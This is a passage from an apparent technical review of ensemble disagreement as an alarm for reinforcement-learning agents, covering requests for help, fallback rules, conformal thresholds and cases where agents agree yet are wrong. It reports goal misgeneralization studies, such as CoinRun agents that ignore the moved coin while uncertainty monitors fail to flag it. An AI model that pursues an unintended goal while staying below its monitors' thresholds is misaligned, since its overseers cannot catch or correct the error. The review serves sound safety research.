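This is good evidence that an ensemble can contain useful information about danger even when combining its actions doesn't prevent accidents. But the signal was the spread of state values, not the split of votes, and the agents were not Q-networks. Also, once the agent has jumped towards the lava, it can't avoid falling in, so a warning one step before the fall comes too late. The spread helped less over the longer windows needed to warn of a fall before the jump.

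### Uncertainty as a reason to ask for advice

Another way to test a measure is to let an agent act on it and see how much it gains. Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, gave DQN agents access to a trained teacher, which they could consult up to 2,000 times while learning. He compared three measures:

- The variance of the Q-values across an ensemble of two to five networks, averaged over all actions.
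- The variance across repeated passes through one network with *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of its units each time.
- The output of a *variance network*, which learns to predict the noise in its own training targets.

The score was the total reward in regular evaluations during training. Nuttall calls it "AUC", which here is the area under a learning curve, not an ROC curve.

| Task | Ensemble | Dropout | Variance network | Baseline |
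| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 1,254 | 1,212 | 1,463 | 1,166 |
| Acrobot | −12,857 | −13,959 | −11,154 | −15,176 |
| Mountain Car | −10,818 | −11,506 | −10,906 | −11,712 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,992 | 1,858 | 1,967 | 1,135 |

The variance network was significantly better than the ensemble on the first two tasks. On the other two, the difference was not significant. Dropout came last of the three on every task. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) also found dropout worse than a ten-network ensemble. Dropout was eight times slower, and the agent learned less efficiently with it.

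The success of the variance network is surprising, since it is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty and advice should help most with missing knowledge. But the benefit of advice also depends on other factors, including when the agent receives it. On Cartpole, the agent using the ensemble hardly asked for advice in the first 30 episodes, while the agent using dropout had spent its whole allowance by then. The results therefore compare measures together with their thresholds, and they don't show which measure best identifies the states where an agent is about to make a mistake.

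Nuttall also tested whether the measures were *calibrated*, meaning that a 90% interval around a predicted Q-value contains the true value 90% of the time. He estimated the true values by playing 100 episodes from the starting state. None of the measures was well calibrated, and most of the intervals were too narrow. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble's calibration error was 1.11 and the variance network's was 5.66, although the two had helped the agent about equally. Good calibration at the start of an episode may therefore be a poor predictor of how useful a measure is later in the episode.

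### Newer tests of value spread and votes

The clearest recent evidence from Q-networks also concerns the spread of values. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025), Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQNs on recordings from a grid world where the agent must open a door of a given colour. The player in the recordings was an expert but always failed in certain cases, such as doors in the north wall. Before each episode, the agent could reject some colours and then had to attempt one of the rest. An agent that rejected the tasks missing from its data would score higher.

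On the largest grids, a single DQN that rejected tasks at random scored 3.39. Ensembles that used randomized prior functions and rejected the tasks with the highest variance scored 4.64 with three members, 6.09 with 15 and 6.53 with 35. On the smallest grids, the 15-member ensemble scored 10.50, almost as high as the 35-member ensemble's 10.58.

A measure of how unfamiliar the starting state looked did worse than random rejection, scoring 2.25 on the largest grids. The recordings included most combinations of layout and task, but lacked a successful way to complete some of them. That gap affects the value of the first move but not how familiar the board looks. The comparison would be more convincing with a baseline that rejects the tasks with the lowest predicted value.

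Votes might have been less useful in this test, because members can agree on the first move towards a door while disagreeing about whether they can open it. They can also cause false alarms. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) describes ten Q-networks that learned to balance a pole by pushing a cart left or right:

| State | Preferred action | Spread of values |
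| --- | --- | --- |
| Pole balanced, either push is fine | about evenly split | lower than in the rare state |
| Pole tilted, a wrong push leads to failure | usually the correct push | not reported |
| Rare state, hardly ever met | about evenly split | high |

An alarm based only on the vote share would treat the balanced pole and the rare state alike. A good agent keeps the pole balanced most of the time, so the alarm would go off constantly. The value spread distinguishes the two cases, which is a reason to test each measure alone and both together.

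Direct tests of votes are easier to find for language models. In *DiscoUQ*, vote share only weakly predicted whether the agents' answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.637 for five agents and 0.569 for three. Adding information about how the agents disagreed, such as how certain the majority sounded, raised the five-agent figure to 0.706. Q-networks differ too much from language models for these figures to carry over, and recent research on Q-networks has concentrated on the spread of their values. Anyone who wants to use votes to flag likely mistakes will probably have to run this test themselves.

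### Choosing a threshold without the new environment

A threshold for value spread doesn't carry over from one task to another. Nuttall's agents asked for advice above 0.05 on Acrobot and above 16 on Lunar Lander. To avoid tuning this number, he also tried a relative threshold, where the agent asked for advice when its uncertainty was higher than in 75% of recent steps. This percentage rose as the agent's rewards improved. The results were similar to those with tuned thresholds. A relative threshold is risky after training, though, because it produces alarms at a similar rate whether recent steps were all safe or all dangerous.

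To choose the threshold, Danesh and colleagues train a second, weaker agent on only a few of the training environments, so that it struggles on the rest much as the finished agent will struggle in new ones. The finished agent acts as the expert that the weak agent can ask for help. They select the threshold with which the weak agent performs best, including the penalty for asking. Methods that used this procedure gave the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. The procedure requires a rough idea of how badly the finished agent will do in new environments, and Danesh and colleagues excluded some environments where they couldn't imitate that performance closely enough.

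A designer can adapt this to the lava board by training a second ensemble on a tenth of the boards and testing it on the others, which produces plenty of mistakes to learn from. This weaker ensemble may also disagree more than the finished one, so the designer should treat its threshold as a starting point and check it with the finished ensemble on reserved boards.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use it to limit the fraction of unsafe situations that a warning system misses. A simple version for an ensemble works as follows:

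1. Collect N episodes that ended in a catastrophe and that played no part in training.
2. For each episode, record the highest doubt score before it was too late to prevent the catastrophe.
3. Sort these N scores and use the lowest as the threshold. The alarm goes off whenever a score reaches it.

If a new dangerous episode comes from the same source as the N recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 scores. The alarm misses the episode only if its score is the lowest, which has a probability of at most 1/(N + 1). With 19 recorded catastrophes, the limit is 5%. If the designer instead sets the alarm threshold at the k-th lowest recorded score, the limit is k/(N + 1). These limits hold for any distribution of doubt scores, even if the scores predict danger poorly.

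The last point is also a weakness, because the guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. Suppose the members were unanimous throughout one of the 19 episodes. The lowest score is then zero disagreement, so the alarm goes off at every step, which makes it useless even though it misses nothing. Conformal prediction doesn't make disagreement a better predictor of mistakes, so the designer still needs the ROC curve to check the false alarm rate.

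Data from safe episodes helps too. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a simulated quadcopter that compares new flights with 25 unsafe ones and a varying number of safe ones. It had fewer false alarms than versions that used only safe or only unsafe flights, with the same guarantee on missed warnings.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of recorded episodes. With nine catastrophes, the average miss rate is at most 10%, but an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too high. The chance that the actual miss rate exceeds 20% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Recording more catastrophes makes this less likely.

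#### Fixing the scale of the value spread

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses conformal calibration to put value spread on a common scale. UNIQ learns from a fixed record and is more cautious in states where its value estimates disagree. On moves kept out of training, it first measures how far the ensemble's average value V is from being consistent from one step to the next:

error = |r + γV(s') − V(s)|

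It then divides the value spread in each state by q, a high quantile of these errors. If q is 0.5, a spread of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and the state counts as well covered by the data. If q is 0.1, the same spread becomes 2.5, and the state counts as uncertain. Like the coefficient of variation, the result doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

In an ablation with one random seed, removing this step lowered the score on one simulated hopping task from 59.3 to 16.1. Scale matters in UNIQ because the scaled spread determines how cautious the learner is.

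The conformal guarantee is that q will be at least as large as a chosen fraction of the errors on new moves like those in the calibration set. It doesn't cover the spread, so a particular state with a scaled spread below 1 may still be unsafe, and Upadhyay describes the step as a global rescaling for this reason. Dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so the ROC curve for a single task stays the same. The guarantee applies only to the networks as they were at calibration, so UNIQ recalculates q periodically during training.

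#### When the environment changes

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Calibrating on reserved lava boards meets this condition if the agent later plays on boards from the same generator, but not if it plays on boards with a purple cell and no calibration board had one.

Khan and Šiljak's experiment shows how far off a threshold can be. They set an alarm to go off in 5% of normal episodes. When they made the floor slippery, the prediction errors more than doubled, but the alarm went off in only 2% of episodes. Recalibrating on the slippery floor could restore the intended alarm rate, but someone would first have to notice that the floor had changed and then collect data on it.

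## Acting on doubt: fallback rules and requests for help

An alarm prevents a mistake only if the agent then does something better than the action it was about to take. The designer can choose from several responses:

- *Reject the action.* The agent ignores the actions about which the members disagree too much and takes the best of the rest.
- *Switch to a fallback policy.* A simple rule takes over, such as "brake and stay in lane".
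- *Stop.* The agent waits or gives up the task.
- *Ask for help.* A person or a stronger program suggests an action or takes control.
- *Record the state.* The designer later adds similar situations to the training, which does nothing for the current episode.

Every response except recording has to come while a good outcome is still possible. An agent next to the lava can still step away, but Kenton and colleagues' CoinRun agent can't avoid the lava once it has jumped.

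The response to an alarm also has to do better than letting the agent continue. Stopping on the lava board earns 0, because the agent runs out of time. If the agent would otherwise end up either at the goal (+1) or in the lava (−1), stopping is better only if more than half of the alarms are real, meaning that the agent would have ended up in the lava. If 14% are real, continuing earns 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 on average, which is better than stopping at every alarm. A helper who always finds the goal would earn 1, and would be worth calling if each call reduced the reward by less than 0.28.

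### Braking in simulated traffic

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten Q-networks with randomized prior functions to drive a truck on a simulated three-lane highway. The trained agent first rejects every action whose coefficient of variation is above a threshold, then takes the remaining action with the highest average Q-value. If no action remains, the truck stays in its lane and brakes hard, at 4 m/s². In familiar traffic the coefficient settled at around 0.01 for the chosen actions, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.02.

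One test put a stationary vehicle in the truck's lane, although every vehicle in training had been moving. The truck was travelling at 25 m/s, and slower cars blocked the next lane. A plain DQN braked too late and crashed. The ensemble's average Q-values also favoured keeping the same speed at first, which would have caused a crash. But the ensemble's disagreement rose above the threshold as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-metre range of the truck's sensors. This triggered the fallback, hard braking, and the truck stopped in time. Stopping from 25 m/s takes about 78 metres at 4 m/s², but 312 metres at 1 m/s², so gentle braking from the same point would not have prevented a crash.

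In another test, a slow vehicle blocked the truck's lane while a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. The DQN changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave changing lanes the highest average value, but with a coefficient above 0.025. Staying in the lane and braking gently had a coefficient of about 0.015, so the truck did that and changed lanes after the car had passed. The fallback wasn't needed because only the lane change had to be rejected.

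These two situations were selected, so they don't show how often the method prevents a crash. Hoel and colleagues measured collision rates in their intersection study, where the threshold was 0.2 and the fallback was to give way. In 100 test episodes with familiar traffic, the ensemble caused occasional collisions without the threshold and none with it, though 100 episodes can't rule out a collision rate of up to about 3%. In one of the collisions without the threshold, the car braked too late, and the disagreement had risen well before the impact.

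They then raised the speed of the other cars to up to 20 m/s, compared with 8 to 12 m/s in training. The threshold prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the fallback took over more often as the speed increased. However, the fallback could brake at up to 10 m/s², while the agent's normal actions were limited to 5 m/s², so some of the improvement may have come from harder braking. A fairer test would give the plain DQN the same emergency braking, triggered by a simple rule such as the distance to the nearest car.

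#### Safety against waiting time

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel and colleagues measured how much time the extra caution adds. A truck had to cross a busy road at an intersection with a blocked view. They made the cars ignore the truck so that bad decisions would cause more collisions. They also replaced the coefficient of variation with the variance. The results are averages over five training runs, each tested on the same 1,000 episodes.

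| Agent | Collisions | Time to cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ten Q-networks, no threshold | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Ten quantile networks, no threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Same, with a limit on aleatoric uncertainty | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Same, with limits on both kinds of uncertainty | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Most of the reduction in collisions came from using a better agent, without any alarm. Limiting aleatoric uncertainty added about 15 seconds per crossing, since the truck waited whenever chance played a large role. Also limiting disagreement among the members eliminated the remaining collisions and added only 1.7 seconds more. A stricter limit on aleatoric uncertainty alone also eliminated collisions, but raised the crossing time to 71.1 seconds.

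When the other cars drove faster than in training, collisions increased significantly for the ten Q-networks with no limit on their disagreement. A strict limit reduced collisions almost to zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck kept waiting. The limit worked less well with too few networks or with too little weight on the prior functions. These settings had made little difference in familiar traffic, so good driving in familiar traffic doesn't show that the limit will work in other conditions.

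All three studies measured the spread of values and chose actions by averaging, so they don't show how well a split vote would work as a trigger.

### Three triggers compared in video streaming

The best comparison of different triggers comes from video streaming. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned agent called Pensieve, which chooses one of six picture qualities for each four-second piece of a video. If it chooses too high a quality for the connection, the video stalls. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple established rule. Pensieve beat this rule on connections like those in its training, but usually did worse than the rule on other connections, and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

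They compared three reasons to switch to the fallback:

- *Novelty*: the recent connection speeds lie outside the region that contains most of the training data.
- *Disagreement among policies*: five agents, trained from different starting weights, assign different probabilities to the six qualities.
- *Disagreement among value functions*: five networks give different estimates of the future reward of a single agent.

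Both disagreement scores excluded the two outputs furthest from the average at each step. This reduces the influence of badly trained networks, but if only two of the five networks differ from the rest, their disagreement can be lost.

To make the comparison fair, the thresholds were set so that all three triggers performed equally well on familiar connections. There, the triggers did better than the fallback but worse than Pensieve alone. They were then tested on 30 mismatched combinations of training and test data, where all three improved on plain Pensieve in the worst case, the average and the median. Disagreement among policies was the least reliable trigger. Its median was slightly higher than those of the other two, but its average was lower than that of random choice. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, while disagreement among value functions had the best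 single result.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even on familiar connections. Matching performance on those connections required a high disagreement threshold, which missed many unfamiliar cases. Votes among Q-networks could have the same problem if several actions are about equally good.

The result is a reason for caution about votes, but it doesn't test them directly, because Pensieve isn't a Q-network and its agents output probabilities. The result for value functions doesn't fully apply to Q-ensembles either. All five value networks estimated returns for the same agent, while each member of a Q-ensemble estimates returns for its own future actions. The spread in a Q-ensemble can therefore also reflect differences in how well the members perform.

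### Asking for advice during training

Hoel and colleagues suggest using alarms to find situations that the training should include, but leave this for future work. An agent that asks an expert for advice while learning already does something similar, because the expert's moves become training data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called RCMP, which uses a network with five heads. It calculates the variance of the heads' Q-values for each action, then averages the variances over all actions. If the average exceeds a fixed threshold and the agent hasn't used up its allowance of advice, the agent takes the expert's action. It learns from the outcome as it would from any other action, so it can eventually outperform the expert.

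The experiments compared RCMP with asking for advice at random and with *importance advising*, where the expert steps in whenever its own Q-values for the best and worst actions are far apart. Importance advising requires the expert to watch every step and doesn't depend on what the learner already knows.

On a grid with holes to avoid, the agent could receive up to 700 steps of advice. RCMP earned about as much reward as importance advising and more than random advice, while using less advice than either. With RCMP, the agent stopped requesting advice once the heads agreed, whereas the other two methods used all 700 steps. In Pong, where the heads estimated the values of states, RCMP earned more reward than all the other methods and again used less advice.

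*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) argues against a fixed threshold because the typical level of uncertainty changes during training. Its agent uses a relative threshold, much like Nuttall's, so it keeps asking for help even after it has mastered the task, whereas RCMP's fixed threshold lets the agent stop.

Chen and colleagues also make more use of each answer. Besides the ordinary Q-learning loss, they train on

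maxₐ [Q(s,a) + M · 1(a ≠ e)] − Q(s,e)

where e is the expert's action, M is a chosen margin, and 1(a ≠ e) is 1 for every other action and 0 for e. If the network values e at 0.5 and another action at 0.6, a margin of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The loss falls to zero once e leads every other action by at least 0.2. On four tasks, this method learned faster than methods that received the same number of demonstrations without choosing when to ask, and its agents surpassed the expert.

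They also point out that well-trained heads of a bootstrapped DQN tend to agree at critical moments and differ where the choice matters less. An agent that asks for help whenever the vote splits could therefore waste many requests on harmless choices. Weighting each dissenting vote by the loss it predicts should reduce this problem.

### Handing over control in unfamiliar environments

Getting help after training is harder if the agent has never worked with the expert before. Danesh and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"). In one environment, the agent learns to find a key and open a door on a 5 by 5 grid, then must do the same on an 8 by 8 grid. Other agents move from easy to hard levels of a video game, or control a robot arm that encounters new shapes and colours. At each step, a rule determines whether the agent or the expert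 acts, so the agent can also take back control. The designer has to choose this rule without access to the expert or the test environments.

Each step the expert takes lowers the score by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, its average is 0.2 points per step, and with α = 0.2 each step lowers the score by 0.04. Leaving the whole episode to the expert then earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, or nothing if α = 1. The final score combines results for different values of α, so an agent can't do well simply by always asking for help.

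Most of the 23 methods tested hand over control when a score calculated from the agent's network passes a threshold. These scores did better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments.

To find out what limited the methods' performance, the researchers first chose the thresholds using the real test conditions. This made little difference in most environments. They then replaced the threshold rule with a neural network trained with the expert in the test conditions, and performance improved substantially in 10 environments. Tuning a threshold more carefully is therefore unlikely to help much if the score contains too little information. In 15 environments, the network worked better when it received the agent's raw observations, and not only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

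Simple scores came close to the trained rule in three environments, including one where the agent has to cross a field of lava. YRC-Bench didn't include disagreement among several networks. Such disagreement would add information that a single network lacks, but a threshold on it would still reduce the situation to one number.

### Learning when a request will help

Disagreement can indicate that the agent needs help, but not whether the helper will do better. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a single Q-network to choose whether a robot exploring difficult terrain should continue alone or ask a person for help. The network learned from 134 simulated episodes, with rewards for exploring new ground and for requests that led to useful help. It also had two extra outputs that learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone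 and with help.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions each, while checking pictures of objects the robot had detected. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, a fixed rule triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the remaining session, the Q-network determined when the robot sent an alert.

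| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload reported by participants | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned requests were better than the fixed rule on all of these measures. In a simulation with expert helpers, the robot explored 199 m² with the fixed rule, which considered only movement and explored area, and 232 m² with the learned requests. A third version, which applied fixed thresholds to the network's two predictions of progress, reached 219 m². The better information from these predictions therefore accounts for about 60% of the gain, and learning when to act on it accounts for the rest.

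None of these rules used disagreement among Q-networks, so the study doesn't show that a learned rule for requesting help is better than an ensemble alarm. Learning such a rule also requires records of past help and its results, which a new system may not have. An ensemble can provide alarms from the start, and its disagreement could later be an input to a learned rule.

### Informing a doctor

In medicine, a program can report its doubt to a doctor, who makes the decision. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each hour it compares nine combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, with three levels of each. The networks learned from hospital records, mainly through a reward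 of +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not.

For each treatment, the system shows the predicted range of outcomes and the disagreement among networks trained on different samples of patients. It also calculates a preference score from the predicted value and the probability that a doctor would choose the treatment, and lowers the score if the networks disagree. The user decides how much weight to give the program relative to doctors' usual practice, and how much disagreement should lower the score.

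Disagreement increased as patients approached death and decreased as survivors approached discharge, probably because severe states are rarer in the records and vary more. The warning is therefore strongest for the sickest patients. This is useful to a doctor who can examine the patient, but the program is least able to help choose a treatment for the patients who most need a good recommendation.

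Nanayakkara and colleagues also tried a voting rule that recommends vasopressors only if a given percentage of the networks agree. Like the other versions, it recommended them increasingly often as death approached. Doctors had given vasopressors only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. This difference doesn't show that the doctors were wrong, because some families had decided to end life-prolonging treatment and the training data didn't include those decisions. Requiring more networks to agree can't correct for this omission, because they all learned from the same records.

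The researchers don't claim that following the program would save more patients than doctors do. They think existing methods for estimating this from past records are unreliable for sepsis, and they say clinical trials will eventually be necessary.

### Late, unstable and ignored alarms

A fallback can be dangerous if it starts too late. Hoel and colleagues' truck would have caused more collisions at the intersection if it had stopped in the middle of the road. Their fallback therefore stops the truck only if it can still stop before the intersection, and otherwise follows the agent's recommendation. From 15 m/s, the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop at its braking limit of 3 m/s². A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but makes the truck wait more often, and no threshold can provide warning of a car that the sensors haven't detected yet.

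People take longer to respond than an automatic fallback does. In Jiang and colleagues' outdoor study, an average of 11 seconds passed between a learned request for help and the robot exploring effectively again. In that time, Hoel and colleagues' highway truck would travel 275 metres, beyond the range of its sensors. A remote helper can guide a slow robot, but a fast vehicle needs an automatic response before help arrives.

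Another problem is that the agent can switch back and forth if its uncertainty stays close to the threshold. Rotman and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring several alarms in a row, three for novelty detection, but didn't test how much this helped. Waiting for two further alarms takes about eight seconds in their task, which is acceptable for a video. The highway truck makes one decision per second and would travel another 50 metres during the wait.

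In the grid experiment, Da Silva and colleagues let the expert keep control until the end of the episode, which prevents switching back and forth but uses more advice. A compromise, which none of these studies tested, would be to use different thresholds for giving up control and taking it back. With nine networks, for example, the agent could ask for help when the winning action gets five votes or fewer, and take back control only when the winning action gets at least eight.

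Waiting can also leave the agent stuck, because the state that caused the alarm may not change. This explains the episodes that ran out of time at Hoel and colleagues' intersection. A designer can set a time limit after which the system calls a person.

Too many requests can overload that person. The fixed rule in Jiang and colleagues' study sent an alert about every 35 seconds, and fewer than half of the alerts led to help and progress. People who receive many useless alerts may start to ignore them (*alert fatigue*). The learned requests came about every 56 seconds and lowered the reported workload, but they didn't significantly change participants' trust in the robot or how useful they found the alerts. The ten-minute sessions were too short to show whether people would ignore the alerts after weeks of use.

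A fixed allowance like RCMP's limits the helper's workload, but an agent that has used it up must continue alone. Running out only slows learning during training in a simulator, but in real traffic the agent would still need an automatic fallback.

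## When the networks agree and are wrong

A unanimous vote is strong evidence only if the networks make their mistakes independently. The best case follows from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which covers juries choosing between two verdicts. For nine Q-networks choosing between two actions, the calculation assumes that exactly one action is right, that each network picks it 70% of the time in every state, and that one network's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

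The probability that at least five of the nine are right is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

C(9,k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. The sum is 90%. All nine are right with a probability of 0.7⁹, or 4.04%, and all nine are wrong with a probability of 0.3⁹, or 0.002%. A unanimous vote is therefore right 99.95% of the time.

Now suppose that in half of the cases, picked at random, all nine members share one verdict, which is right 70% of the time. In the other half they are independent as before. Each member is still right 70% of the time, but unanimity is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

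| | Always independent | Shared verdict in half of the cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The majority is right | 90% | 80% |
| The vote is unanimous | 4% | 52% |
| A unanimous vote is right | 99.95% | 71% |
| A split vote is right | 90% | 90% |

With shared verdicts, a unanimous vote is barely more reliable than a single member and less reliable than a split vote, because a split can only occur when the members are independent. Adding members doesn't help. With the same amount of sharing, a unanimous vote is right 76% of the time for three members but only 70% for 25, since 25 independent members almost never all agree. Even if the members share a verdict in only 1% of cases, a unanimous vote of nine is wrong 6% of the time instead of 0.05%.

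Some kinds of state are likely to mislead most members at once. If each member is right 85% of the time in four fifths of the states but only 10% of the time in the rest, it is still right 70% of the time overall. A unanimous vote of nine is then right only about 71% of the time, even though the members' mistakes are independent within each kind of state. The designer can't tell from the votes whether the members are right, because nine right members and nine wrong ones both produce a 9-0 result, so the designer has to compare unanimous votes with what happened afterwards.

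### What the members have in common

Separate training gives each member its own starting weights and sometimes its own sample of the data. Most other things are usually the same for all of them:

- *The training environments.* If no board had a purple cell, no member had a chance to learn what purple cells do.
- *The reward.* If the designer of a driving agent forgot to penalize hitting a cyclist, every member will learn that it costs nothing, and more training will only make them agree more firmly.
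- *The architecture and its input.* In one maze task, the agents received pictures shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that this made the line the agents were looking for invisible about half of the time. No number of extra members could recover it.
- *The learned features.* Heads on a shared body use the same features by design. Separate networks can also settle on the same ones if these are the easiest to learn, and shared targets make members more alike still.

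A simple identity shows why the value spread misses such mistakes. The members' average squared error is

(average estimate − true value)² + variance across members

Suppose nine networks value a step at 0.80 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the step leads into lava and its true value is −1. The squared error of their average is 3.24, and the variance among them is 0.0004. Only the variance can be calculated without knowing the true value.

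Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete", partly because they leave out the first term. In their example, an ensemble was trained to fit a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, kept the networks from learning the oscillations. They all learned much the same wrong curve, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was low there. The networks also predicted their own margin of error, which attributed the misfit to noise in the data.

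### Every member can learn the same wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designer intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes PPO agents trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Running right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. The behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

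A PPO agent's value network, which estimates the value of each state, is the part most like a Q-network. In these agents, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. Nine such networks could agree closely about a level where the coin had been moved and all be wrong about where the reward is.

However, the value network and the policy had not learned exactly the same goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept running through it in all 114 cases. Comparing an agent's value network with its policy might therefore reveal a mistake that several copies of either would share, though the experiment didn't test this comparison as a way to detect mistakes.

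Goal misgeneralization is hard to notice because the agent still acts competently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for it by scoring agents on two rewards, the intended one and a suspected substitute that was never used in training. In levels where the two goals conflict, the agents were still capable enough to pursue the substitute. A designer who suspects a particular wrong goal can run the same check on an ensemble's recorded episodes.

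#### When the random seed changes the goal

Separately trained agents don't always learn the same wrong goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They usually went for the gem, as if they had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this maze to find out how much this choice depends on the seed.

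Most of the first 100 agents also strongly preferred the gem to the red line, so a vote among them would usually have been lopsided. When the alternative was a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. This seems to be because yellow consists of red and green light, and each agent had learned to find the yellow line mainly through one of these colour channels, or through both. With the background textures removed, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one.

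An ensemble could detect the ambiguity in that last test. If each of nine members had an even chance of either preference, all nine would match only 0.4% of the time. Rare preferences are harder to find. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An ensemble of nine would include such an agent less than 2% of the time. Training with different seeds can reveal that the training left a choice open, but only if the less common preference appears often enough for the ensemble to include it.

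### Asking for help when the coin has moved

None of these experiments tested whether votes among Q-networks can show that the coin has moved. Kenton and colleagues tested their CoinRun ensembles on avoiding lava, where they did no better than a single agent. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, but they used the uncertainty of a single PPO agent. The agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end and could ask for help from an expert that had trained with coins in random places.

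The agent asked for help when its action probabilities looked uncertain by one of five measures, such as a low maximum probability or high entropy. With each measure, it reached the coin more often than when it never asked, but it did significantly better when it asked equally often at random. It rarely asked near the coin and asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already run past the coin.

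To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules for requesting help directly on levels with moved coins. The first, which used the raw picture, requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The second, which used only the agent's internal features, requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% of steps without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, an uncertainty measure calculated from them can't respond to the coin's position. The same would be true of an ensemble if every member had learned to ignore the coin.

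### Agreement on a slippery floor

*Nothing to Disagree About* examines a change in physics instead of a change in the goal. Khan and Šiljak studied not Q-networks but world models, which predict what will happen after an action. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed vision network converts each picture into features. Three separately trained predictors then use the last three pictures, the action, and the pusher's position and velocity to predict the next features. A separate program converts the predicted features into a position for the block, so the error can be measured in pixels.

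Under familiar conditions, disagreement tracked error fairly well one step ahead. The rank correlation was 0.56, where 1 means that disagreement and error put the predictions in the same order and 0 means no relation. It was still 0.41 after accounting for how far the block had moved. But when the predictors used their own predictions as input to predict further ahead, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. A planner relies on these longer predictions, for which disagreement is least informative about error.

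Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change. In this test, the predictors received real pictures at every step and predicted only one step ahead.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
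| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | no real change | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the predictors became much less accurate but agreed more. The lighting raised disagreement the most, although it didn't affect the block. The shove was impossible to foresee, so the lack of disagreement at that moment is no surprise. But two steps later, when the predictors' input showed the displaced block, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level.

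The features contained information about the slippery floor, but the predictors weren't using it. A small classifier could distinguish the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier pictures with copies of the latest one, which removed all signs of motion, the prediction error changed by a few percent at most. Replacing them with pictures from another run raised the error by 6–65%. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier pictures but not the block's motion between them.

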